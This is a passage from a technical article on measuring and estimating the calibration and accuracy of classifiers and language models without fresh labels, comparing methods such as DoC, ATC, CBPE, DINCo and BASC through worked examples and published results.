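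Under their Proposition 1, an operator who assumes nothing about the classifier can determine its accuracy on the new data only if the known facts, together with assumptions about what has changed, already fix how likely each label is for each new input. An operator who knew those probabilities could choose the most likely label for every input. In general, then, working out a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

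The proof resembles the one for scores. Suppose there are two labels, and two accounts of the new data both fit everything the operator knows. Take a classifier that, on inputs where the accounts differ, always picks the label that is less likely under the first account than under the second. Its accuracy must be lower if the first account is true than if the second is, and the operator cannot tell which is true.

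It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of distribution shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two standard kinds. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness in every patient with a fever and in nobody else. The old data cover 1,000 patients. Of the 500 who were ill, 450 had a fever, and of the 500 who were healthy, 150 did. The classifier was correct for 75% of the patients with a fever and 87.5% of those without, and it reports those two numbers as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on the old data, where its mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%.

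Now 1,000 new patients arrive, 720 of them with a fever, and nobody yet knows who is ill. The classifier's mean confidence is 0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.875 = 0.785. If this is covariate shift, the probability of illness is unchanged both for patients with a fever and for those without, so the classifier is right about 540 + 245 = 785 patients and is still calibrated.

If the change is label shift, the illness has become more common. Now 700 people are ill, and 630 of them have a fever. So do 90 of the 300 healthy people, which again makes 720 people with a fever. The classifier is now right about 630 + 210 = 840 patients, so it is underconfident by 5.5 points overall. Its two confidence levels are also reversed, because it is right about 87.5% of the patients with a fever and 75% of those without. The operator sees the same fevers and the same scores whichever shift occurred.

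An operator can estimate accuracy with a justified assumption about the shift. For example, an operator who knows that an epidemic has started can assume label shift and correct for it. Garg and colleagues propose a method, average thresholded confidence, that often works well on real data, though it must fail under some shifts.

Labels for the new answers may be unreliable, for example when another language model assigns them. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that labels from a single annotator with unknown error rates do not generally determine the calibration error. In its example, two pairs of approval rates fit the annotator's labels equally well. The calibration error is 0.125 if the annotator approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and about 0.156 if the rates are 90% and 10%.

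If we don't know a judge's error rates, we may also be unable to tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average. Suppose a judge approves 65% of a model's answers and the model's mean confidence is 0.72. If the judge approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, the model's accuracy is (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 75%, and it is slightly underconfident. If those rates are 90% and 10%, its accuracy is (0.65 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 69%, and it is slightly overconfident. Marking a few dozen of the same answers by hand would give a rough estimate of the judge's error rates.

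### Proving overconfidence without an answer key

The proof about scores has a gap that an operator can use. It allows any combination of right and wrong answers, but the questions may not. If something about the questions guarantees that accuracy is at most u, then

mean gap ≥ m − u,

and any mean confidence above u proves overconfidence. No answer has to be looked up. There are at least three ways to obtain such a limit.

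Suppose a question has four mutually exclusive options, and an operator asks a model separately how confident it is that each one is correct. The model reports 70%, 50%, 40% and 20%, which average 45%. At most one of the four claims can be true, so their accuracy is at most 25%, and the model is overconfident about them by at least 20 percentage points on average.

If at most one of k options can be right and their confidences add up to S, the model's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy on those options by at least (S − 1)/k. If exactly one option must be right, the difference is exactly (S − 1)/k, so a total below 100% proves underconfidence. To judge the model overall, the operator should average over many questions, since a total of 180% on one question and 20% on another would cancel out.

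Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran this kind of test on six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used MMLU questions, which have four options and one correct answer each. They presented each option in turn as the model's own answer and measured confidence in three ways. They asked for a percentage, asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and computed the probability of the word "true" when the model judged the answer. Confidence across the four options should total 100%, but the average total across the models ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method.

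Dividing the totals by four gives a mean confidence of roughly 50% to 79% in claims that are true 25% of the time, so mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 25 to 54 points. When the researchers presented the same options as a user's answers, the totals fell to between about 135% and 243%, which still leaves a gap of 9 to 36 points.

High totals are not inevitable. Before instruction tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.021 over all four options, with the probability of "true" as its confidence. The mean gap cannot exceed the ECE, so its totals must have averaged between 92% and 108%. The instruction-tuned version had an ECE of 0.65 on the same measure, compared with 0.75 for a model that reported 100% for every option.

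An operator usually cares about the one answer the model chooses, and the bound does not cover that answer. Suppose a model reports confidences of 70%, 50%, 40% and 20% in the four options on every question, and its top option is right 70% of the time. Its confidence in the chosen answer is then perfectly calibrated. All of the overconfidence is in the other three options, which receive 37% confidence on average but are right only 10% of the time on average. High totals are a good reason to check the chosen answers, but they do not prove that the model is overconfident in them.

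**Disagreement between repeated answers.** The second limit does apply to the answers a model gives. Suppose an operator asks a model five times what year a bridge opened, and it answers 1931, 1931, 1931, 1937 and 1929, each time with 90% confidence. Only one year can be right, so accuracy over the five answers is at most 60%, the share of the most common answer. The model is therefore overconfident about them by at least 30 percentage points.

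Accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that match the most common answer to each question, averaged over the questions. With two answers per question, this limit is 1 − d/2, where d is the share of questions on which the two answers differ. If the operator put the 200 questions to a model twice, with a mean confidence of 0.85 both times, and the answers differed on 40% of the questions, accuracy over all 400 answers could be at most 80%, and the model would be overconfident by at least 5 points.

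The limit applies to all the sampled answers together. If the operator keeps just the most common answer to each question, that answer may be right every time, even if it makes up only 60% of the samples. The operator also has to match answers by meaning, because counting "Britain" and "the United Kingdom" as different answers would make the limit too low.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers proves much less than disagreement does. If model B gave the same 100 wrong answers every time, the limit would be 100%. Training can produce errors this stable, so a model that always agrees with itself may still be heavily overconfident.

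Treating disagreement as an estimate of the error rate is therefore risky. Garg and colleagues tested a method that does this with two image classifiers trained separately on the same data. The classifiers' average error rate is only guaranteed to be at least half their rate of disagreement, but the method assumes the two rates are equal. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.8 percentage points on natural variants of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 24.4 points on shifted versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

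An operator can also ask questions that have no correct answer, such as questions about a person or court case that does not exist, or multiple-choice questions whose four options are all false. If the model has to answer and cannot object to the question, its accuracy is zero, so it is overconfident by the full amount of its mean confidence. Mixing such questions into a larger set limits accuracy on the whole set. If 20 of 200 questions have no correct answer, accuracy is at most 90%, so a mean confidence of 95% would be at least 5 points too high.

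The questions must have no correct answer. The unknowable questions in *ConfidenceBench* don't meet this requirement, because each had a correct option and the models chose it more often than chance. A model may also be overconfident only on trick questions. For example, a model that invents details about a fictitious court case may be well calibrated on real ones.

None of these tests can show that a model is calibrated. Suppose a model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the other three. The total is 100%, so the mean gap over the four options is zero. If the right option is always one of the three at 1%, the model is wrong on every question at 97% confidence, and its ECE over the four options is 0.485. The model could also pass the disagreement test by giving the same wrong answer every time.

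### Correcting scores with the same ideas

Two recent methods go beyond these bounds and use them to adjust the scores. Both need an assumption that the bounds did not.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) apply the rule for exclusive options to open questions, which have no list of options. Their method, DINCo, has the model generate several alternative answers, called distractors, and report its confidence in each separately. They suspect that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is shown. For example, a model that has never heard of an actor might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

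DINCo divides the model's confidence in its main answer by its total confidence across all the candidates, unless that total is below 100%. If the model gives 70% to the main answer and 50%, 40% and 20% to the others, the main answer's score falls to 70/180, or 39%. A separate language model checks for other candidates that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer, and DINCo gives these less weight. DINCo then averages the result with the share of answers that match the main one when the model is asked the question repeatedly. If three out of five match, the final score is (39% + 60%) / 2, or about 49%.

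Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that DINCo's ECE was on average 0.077 lower than the best competing method's on TriviaQA, 0.092 lower on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, and 0.055 lower on claims in generated biographies. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.240 for the raw scores to 0.097 with DINCo, and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.88. The scores also became less saturated, as two randomly chosen answers had different scores 99.8% of the time with DINCo, compared with 67% for the raw scores.

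DINCo's gains varied a good deal between models. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.131 lower than the best competitor's for GPT-4.1 but only 0.010 lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On TriviaQA, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had an ECE of 0.177 with DINCo and 0.104 with a simpler method that uses the probability of the answer's text. The check for overlapping distractors is essential. Without it, dividing by the total raised Qwen3-8B's ECE to 0.358, worse than leaving the scores unadjusted.

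The division assumes that the model inflates its confidence in all the candidates by the same factor. If the model in the earlier example reports 70% for its chosen answer and is right 70% of the time, lowering that calibrated score to 39% makes it underconfident by 31 points. DINCo does well on these benchmarks because the model's confidence in its main answers was inflated too, which the researchers could confirm only with labels.

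Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, introduce BASC, which puts each question in an unlabeled set to the model twice and records only whether the two answers agree. One result reveals little about a single question. But if the model answers many questions with a confidence of about 0.95 and repeats its answer on 70% of them, 0.70 is a good estimate of its consistency at that confidence level. BASC fits a non-decreasing curve from the original scores to the rate of agreement. After that, it needs only one answer per question.

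Across 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions, the average ECE was 0.197 for token probabilities and 0.268 for verbalized confidence. The versions of BASC reduced ECE to between 0.069 and 0.084, while a version trained on labels reached 0.051. When BASC only adjusted the token probabilities, calibration improved but AUROC stayed at about 0.65, so the scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

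BASC comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee concerns agreement. If S is the chance that a second answer would match the first, the error in the adjusted confidence C is limited by

| E[Y | C] − C | ≤ | E[S | C] − C | + | E[Y − S | C] |.

The first term on the right measures how poorly C predicts agreement. On average, it shrinks as the unlabeled set grows, but its guaranteed upper bound falls roughly with the inverse sixth root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many questions. The second term measures how much agreement differs from correctness, and unlabeled data cannot reduce it.

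The difference between agreement and correctness can be large. Zollo and colleagues also used the rate of agreement among 100 answers to each question directly as the confidence score. With so many answers, that rate is nearly exact, so almost all of the remaining error comes from this difference. ECE was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on the factual questions. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that BASC may fail when a model is consistently wrong.

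Agreement between a model's answers can also be lower than its accuracy. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and two others 20% each, two independently sampled answers match with probability 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. The model's accuracy is 60% if the most common answer is right, 20% if one of the others is right, and 0% if none is.

Other label-free corrections have had similarly uneven results. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports one that lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B on MMLU from 0.175 to 0.048, about the same level as a correction fitted with labels achieved. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the same method lowered ECE only from 0.286 to 0.142, while the correction with labels reached 0.037. An operator with no labels would not have known which result to expect.

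## The case for estimating accuracy from confidence and a labeled reference set

An operator can label a reference set of a model's earlier answers once to measure how its confidence compared with its accuracy. If that relationship still holds, the operator can use the confidence scores on new, unlabeled answers to estimate how accuracy has changed. This is a middle position between relying on the distribution of scores alone and concluding nothing until someone labels the new answers.

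Confidence scores alone are compatible with any accuracy, so each method must assume that something stays the same between the reference set and the new data. The methods differ mainly in what they assume stays the same.

### Four estimates from the same scores

Suppose a model answered 1,000 reference questions. It reported 0.95 confidence on 800 of them and got 720 right, and it reported 0.70 on the other 200 and got 80 right. Its accuracy was 0.80 and its mean confidence was 0.90. It then answers 1,000 new questions, reporting 0.95 on 640 and 0.70 on 360, so its mean confidence falls to 0.86.

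The simplest estimator, average confidence, uses the model's mean confidence on the new answers as its estimate of accuracy, which here is 86%. It needs no reference set, but it is right only if the mean gap on the new answers is zero. There is reason to doubt that here, because the model was 10 points overconfident on the reference set.

Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed, adds the change in mean confidence to the reference accuracy:

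estimated accuracy = 0.80 + (0.86 − 0.90) = 0.76.

This is right if the mean gap is unchanged. Guillory and colleagues also tried a version that estimates how fast accuracy falls as confidence falls. They distorted labeled images with effects such as noise and fitted a line to the results. If accuracy fell twice as fast as confidence on the distorted images, the 4-point fall in this example would become an 8-point fall, giving a prediction of 72%. This version assumes that real changes follow the same line as artificial ones.

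Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates accuracy using a confidence cut-off. The operator sets the cut-off so that the share of reference answers above it equals the reference accuracy. The share of new answers above the same cut-off is the estimated accuracy on those answers. Any cut-off between 0.70 and 0.95 works here, since 80% of the reference answers lie above it. Only 64% of the new answers do, so ATC predicts 64% accuracy.

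Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) calibrates the scores first. In the reference set, answers at 0.95 were right 90% of the time and answers at 0.70 were right 40% of the time, so CBPE replaces 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.40. The average over the new answers is then

0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.72.

The estimate is correct if accuracy at each confidence level is the same as in the reference set. When confidence scores take many values, software usually fits a never-decreasing curve of accuracy against confidence instead of treating each value separately.

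| Method | What must hold on the new answers | Estimated accuracy | Implied mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The mean gap is zero | 86% | 0 |
| DoC | The mean gap is the same as in the reference set | 76% | +10 points |
| ATC | Wrong answers above the cut-off equal right answers below it | 64% | +22 points |
| CBPE | Accuracy at each confidence level is the same as in the reference set | 72% | +14 points |

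The last column matters most to an operator checking for overconfidence. Average confidence sets the mean gap to zero in advance, and the basic form of DoC keeps it at its old value. Both may estimate accuracy well, but neither can show that a model has become more overconfident. ATC and CBPE can, because their implied gap depends on how the new scores are distributed.

DoC corrects for a known bias, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the reference set. If that gap is g, and the gap on the new answers is h, average confidence errs by h and DoC by h − g. DoC is closer whenever h has the same sign as g and is more than half its size. For example, if the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, DoC errs by 2 points and average confidence by 8. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, give a stricter condition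 that this example contradicts, that DoC can improve on average confidence only if the miscalibration gets worse.

Accuracy equals the share of answers above the cut-off, plus the share that are right but below it, minus the share that are wrong but above it. ATC uses only the first share as its estimate, so it is correct only when the other two are equal. They were equal in the reference set, with 80 answers of each kind. If accuracy stays at 90% above the cut-off and 40% below it, the new answers include 144 right ones below the cut-off and 64 wrong ones above it. True accuracy is then 72%, and the ATC estimate is 8 points too low.

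### Margins of error and other measures

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that for a calibrated model, average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy and converges on it as the number of answers grows. They also derive a margin of error from the Poisson binomial distribution, which describes how the number of right answers varies by chance, as in the earlier calculation for the 200 answers. For 500 new answers in the same proportions as the example, the CBPE estimate would be 72%, give or take 3.3 points, at the 95% level.

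That margin covers only random variation in the new answers. The reference set adds more uncertainty. The measured gap of +10 points has a 95% margin of about 2 points with 1,000 reference labels and about 7 points with 100. Neither margin accounts for a possible change in the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

An operator can also use calibrated scores to predict how many of the answers they accept will be wrong. Suppose the operator accepts all 640 new answers with a reported confidence of 0.95. The raw scores imply that 32 of them are wrong, but the calibrated scores imply 64.

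For a model that sorts cases into two classes, the same sums give the number of each kind of error. Suppose a fraud detector flags 100 payments with an average calibrated fraud probability of 0.90 and passes 900 with an average of 0.05. The operator should expect 90 correct flags, 10 false alarms and 45 missed frauds. Precision (the share of flags that are correct) is then 90%, and recall (the share of frauds caught) is 90/135, or 67%.

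Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources*, applied CBPE to classifiers that identify quasars from their brightness and colors. They trained the classifiers on a small sample from one range of sky positions and tested them across the rest. The F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.8 at most positions but dropped to about 0.2 in two places where the Milky Way adds many more stars. CBPE predicted both drops without labels for the new objects, and its estimates were off by an average of 11% to 12% of the true score.

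### Results on shifted data

The early tests used image classifiers. Guillory and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on new photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Accuracy fell by an average of 23 points. Average confidence overestimated accuracy, while DoC with a fitted line cut the prediction error by nearly half compared with other methods.

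In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on a wider range of shifts. The table gives the average error in percentage points after temperature scaling, which calibrates a classifier by dividing its raw outputs by a constant fitted to labeled data.

| New data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts from ImageNet | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Natural shifts from handwritten digits (MNIST) | 14.8 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
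| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| New subpopulations, Entity-13 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| New subpopulations, Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Average confidence and DoC give nearly the same estimates because temperature scaling leaves little gap between confidence and accuracy on the reference set for DoC to subtract. Without temperature scaling, the error on the natural ImageNet shifts was 18.1 points for average confidence and 8.1 points for DoC.

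ATC was clearly the best of the three, but these figures come from a version that scores each image by entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier divides its probability among the classes. A language model that reports a single percentage does not provide this information. The version of ATC that uses only the highest probability had an error of 2.2 points on the ImageNet shifts and 10 to 20 points on new subpopulations.

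Kivimäki and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained seven common types of classifier on simulated two-class data, gradually increased the share of hard cases, and estimated accuracy in batches of 500. With calibrated scores and classes separated by a straight line, the average error was 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for DoC and 4.9 for ATC. In a separate simulation with scores calibrated by construction, ATC underestimated accuracy more and more as the shift grew. This follows from the counting argument above, since falling confidence moves right answers below a fixed cut-off.

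ATC therefore did best on images where classifiers became more overconfident, and worst on data where they stayed calibrated. To decide whether to use ATC, an operator would have to know which of these is happening, but that is much of what ATC is meant to detect.

CBPE had mixed results on real tabular data. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on each of eight datasets and drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases, both from data like the training data and from shifted data. On data like the training data, CBPE's accuracy estimates were off by at most 0.41 points on average. On the shifted data, their average error can be compared with the error from assuming that accuracy has not changed.

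| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Error if no change assumed | CBPE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 94.2% | 58.6% | 35.6 | 31.6 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7% | 87.9% | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 4.4 | 3.63 |
| Food Stamps | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 | 1.60 |
| Hospital Readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 4.1 | 1.94 |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 6.6 | 6.21 |
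| Income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 1.8 | 1.69 |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.2% | 1.1 | 0.14 |

CBPE had less error than assuming no change on all eight datasets. It removed most of that baseline error on College Scorecard and Unemployment and about half on Hospital Readmission, but less than a third on each of the other five. The smallest errors are probably averages in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other, because one answer in a batch of 500 changes accuracy by 0.2 points.

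An estimate can be precise but badly wrong, as it was on the ASSISTments data from an online tutoring system. True accuracy fell to 58.6% while the estimate stayed near 90%, and two standard deviations of the error across batches came to only 0.9 points. The classifier's calibration error had risen from 0.26 to 31.9 points. Across all the datasets, calibration error and the error in estimated accuracy had a correlation of 0.96. Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that estimating performance comes down to keeping the model calibrated. CBPE therefore works best on models that are already calibrated, which is the very thing an operator checking for miscalibration doesn't yet know.

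Researchers still use the older estimators as baselines, for example in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), and large errors persist. In one group of 12 natural shifts in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), DoC's estimates were off by an average of 52 points and ATC's by 36. Fitting the estimators separately for each class reduced the errors to 36 and 27 points. In another comparison, the same change cut DoC's error from 20 points to 3, so a single correction for all classes can hide large differences between them.

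### When the reference set no longer applies

Garg and colleagues drew the new subpopulations in their tests from broad classes made up of narrower ones. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. The reference set contained no images of the new subpopulations, so it could not be used to measure how often the classifier would be right about them at a given confidence. On Living-17, an animal dataset, DoC's estimates were off by 24.4 points on new subpopulations. Fitting a line to labeled shifts within the familiar subpopulations reduced the error to 13.3 points, still more than ATC's 10.2 without any fitting.

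A change in the proportions of familiar inputs can make the estimate badly wrong. In one simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues, the true boundary between the classes was curved, but logistic regression can only draw a straight one. Its calibrated scores had an error of 0.1 points on the original mix of easy and hard cases. At the largest shift, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8% and average confidence was off by 26.8 points, even though the probability of each label for a given input had not changed.

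This is a milder form of the earlier constant-score problem. The classifier gave the same confidence to cases with different chances of being right, and the mix of cases at each score changed. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) lists covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes, as the condition that average confidence and ATC require. The simulation shows that covariate shift is not enough, because the scores must also separate the cases whose proportions change.

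An operator who can see the inputs can partly correct for this by giving more weight to reference answers that resemble the new questions. If a kind of question has become three times as common, each reference answer of that kind counts three times. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAPE, a method that adapts the calibration to the new mix of inputs. Weighting cannot help with kinds of questions that the reference set lacks.

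Weighting also cannot help when the correct answers change but the questions do not, which statisticians call concept shift. Suppose a model answers tax questions with 80% accuracy, and a new law changes the correct answer to 30% of them. If the model gives its old answers with its old confidence, and was equally accurate on the affected and unaffected questions, accuracy falls to 56%. Every estimator still returns the same figure as before, because its inputs have not changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which examines monitoring for automated risk decisions, therefore treats confidence as evidence of reliability only on the assumption that no such change has occurred, and notes that checking calibration requires periodic labels.

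### Why saturation defeats the estimators

All four methods work only if confidence changes when accuracy does. If mean confidence stays at its maximum while accuracy falls, the change in confidence is zero, so DoC predicts no fall in accuracy. The o-series models described earlier come close to this. The table uses their scores on grade-school arithmetic as the reference set and applies the estimators to their scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

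| Model | Change in mean confidence | Average confidence predicts | DoC predicts | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | −7 points | 93% | 89.4% | 8.0% |
| o3-mini | −4 points | 96% | 92.2% | 13.4% |
| o4-mini | −22 points | 77% | 74.9% | 18.1% |
| o3 | −29 points | 55% | 67.7% | 20.3% |

Users' questions can become harder without warning, so a mismatch like the one between arithmetic and an expert exam can arise even though nobody would knowingly choose it. The o3 row shows another danger, because o3 was underconfident on arithmetic and DoC therefore raised an estimate that was already too high.

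ATC fails differently, when many scores are tied. Suppose 96% of a model's scores are exactly 0.95, 2% are higher and 2% are lower, and its reference accuracy is 80%. A cut-off at or below 0.95 leaves at least 98% of the answers at or above it, and a higher cut-off leaves at most 2%, so no cut-off gives 80%. If the new scores have the same distribution, ATC can only return an estimate near 0% or 100%, whatever the accuracy. Counting the 2% of higher scores and a random 13 in 16 of the tied answers would give 80% on both sets, but this only repeats the reference accuracy.

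The nearest-neighbor classifier in Kivimäki and colleagues' simulations labels a case by a vote among the five most similar training examples, so its confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With uncalibrated scores, ATC's estimate of the classifier's accuracy was off by 22 points even before any shift. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that language models' verbalized scores also bunch on a few values, which limits the usable cut-offs.

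CBPE does somewhat better, since calibration would replace the usual score of 0.95 with roughly 0.80, correctly showing that the model was overconfident on the reference set. But if the model produces the same scores next month, CBPE will estimate 80% accuracy again, even if the true accuracy has halved.

### Tests on language models

For some language models, mean confidence on a new task is related to performance on it. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had models predict a missing column in tables of data. GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabeled examples correlated strongly with its performance on that task. The smaller models' predictions of their own performance had little relation to the results. The study measured performance by how well the predictions ranked the cases, so the correlation does not show that GPT-4o's confidence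 matched its accuracy.

How well a reference set carries over to new questions depends on what was learned from it. According to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), confidence estimators trained on labeled questions mostly learn which kinds of question are easy, which helps little on different questions. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, did at least as well as the trained estimators on familiar questions and much better on unfamiliar ones.

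*Shared Doubt* (2026) tested confidence estimators trained in one language on answers in another. Calibration carried over best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. This is a problem for monitoring, because an operator most needs the estimate when accuracy has changed.

A correction fitted on one set of questions can make calibration worse on another. Zollo and colleagues tested their agreement-based method, BASC, on languages and subjects that differed from those used to fit it. Across languages, its best version had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But when fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, the version that adjusts token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities. They infer that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes between datasets. BASC fits its correction to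 agreement instead of labels, but CBPE also relies on the relationship it fits staying the same on new data.

It is safer to use the estimates to decide when to collect new labels. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) did this for safety classifiers, which are language models that mark each exchange with a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They trained small models on the classifier's internal activity to estimate the probability that each verdict was right under the operator's own policy. On held-out data, these estimates had an ECE of 0.011 to 0.014.

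Sandoval and Topcu's monitor raises an alarm when low estimates become more frequent than in normal traffic. To test it, they mixed in growing amounts of material from ten categories of harm that the training data had left out. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5% new material. Labeling and refitting after each alarm restored the earlier performance in 79 of the 100 runs within a tight labeling budget. They acknowledge that the monitor can miss a decline in performance that leaves the frequency of low estimates unchanged.

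Another way to time the labeling is to track the estimate's own uncertainty. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) addresses gradual changes in the data, where small errors can add up. When the uncertainty passes a limit, the method selects the cases that contribute most to it for labeling. This works for slow change, but a sudden change can break the relationship between old and new data before the uncertainty rises.

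### Calibration error under label shift

If an operator can justify assuming label shift, in which only the mix of classes changes, they can use the reference set to estimate calibration error directly. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) estimate how common each class has become and reweight the labeled reference data to match.

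The fever example from the previous section shows the steps. In the old data, 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones had a fever, and half of the patients were ill. Among the new patients, 72% have a fever. If p is the new share of ill patients, then

0.90p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.72,

so p = 0.70. Each ill patient in the old data now counts 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 times and each healthy one 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 times. The 450 ill and 150 healthy patients with a fever become 630 and 90, which reproduces the reversed confidence levels found earlier. Accuracy differs from confidence by 12.5 points in both groups, so the estimated ECE is 0.125, without a single new label.

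Popordanoska and colleagues found that the method gave reliable estimates on several image datasets, and that the estimates improved when they supplied the true class frequencies. The method's weakness is that it assumes a particular kind of shift. If the change in the fever data had been covariate shift, the classifier would still be perfectly calibrated, so the estimate of 0.125 would be entirely wrong. The method also requires that no new classes appear.

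The same reasoning can be applied to a language model by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. The assumption is then that right answers carry the same range of confidence as before, and so do wrong ones, but their proportions have changed. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean confidence of right and wrong answers in the reference set,

estimated accuracy = (new mean confidence − μ₀) / (μ₁ − μ₀).

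For the model with 1,000 reference answers, mean confidence is μ₁ = 0.925 on right answers and μ₀ = 0.80 on wrong ones, so a new mean of 0.86 gives an accuracy of 0.06/0.125, or 48%. CBPE gave 72% from the same scores, and each figure is correct under its method's assumptions. The estimate is more trustworthy when the difference μ₁ − μ₀ is larger. With a difference of 0.125, each one-point change in mean confidence changes the estimated accuracy by 8 points. If the difference were only 0.01, a random one-point change would move the estimate by 100 points.

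## The case for first testing whether confidence varies with correctness

The label-shift estimate is least reliable when right and wrong answers have nearly the same mean confidence. Such scores are also of little use for sorting right answers from wrong ones, whatever their overall mean. Cacioli, who measured the ceiling rates of small open-weight models, borrows a rule from clinical psychology that anyone measuring miscalibration should first check that the scores are related to correctness at all.

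### Constant scores and miscalibrated ones

Model B, from the earlier pair with identical scores, was overconfident by 35 points but still right more often at higher confidence. An operator who has correctness labels for its answers can replace each score with the model's accuracy at that score, for example changing 0.95 to 0.60. This calibrates the model on those answers without changing their ranking.

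A model that reports 0.85 on every answer and is right half the time also has a mean gap of +35 points and an ECE of 0.35, but the same repair turns every 0.85 into 0.50. The scores are then calibrated but don't help in deciding which answers to accept. No other formula would do better, because any formula gives identical scores the same output. Even when scores differ, Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve, doesn't change their order, as *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) notes.

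In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of signal while studying groups of AI agents that discuss a problem, with the most confident agent speaking next. On olympiad mathematics, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reported a mean confidence of 79% and was right 52% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.72. The researchers fitted a never-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy and applied it to held-out answers. This reduced ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 and barely changed AUROC.

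The repair changes which answers pass a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.7 on the raw scores would have accepted 75% of the answers, and 59% of those were right. The same threshold on the repaired scores would have accepted 14%, and 91% of those were right.

The repair reduced ECE just as well for Google's gemma-4-31B-it, from about 0.44 to below 0.01 on both benchmarks. But the model's AUROC was 0.54 on one benchmark and 0.44 on the other before the repair, and only 0.54 and 0.53 after it. The fitted curve must have been nearly flat, giving most answers a score close to the overall accuracy of 49%. Using the raw scores to choose the speaker was worse than choosing at random. The most confident agent was right 40% of the time on one benchmark and 36% on the other, while a randomly picked agent would have been right 46% and 47% of the time.

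The less informative of two confidence signals can even have the lower ECE. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared two kinds of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Rescaled verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But the verbalized scores had a low ECE largely because they clustered near 28%. Agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 compared with 0.171).

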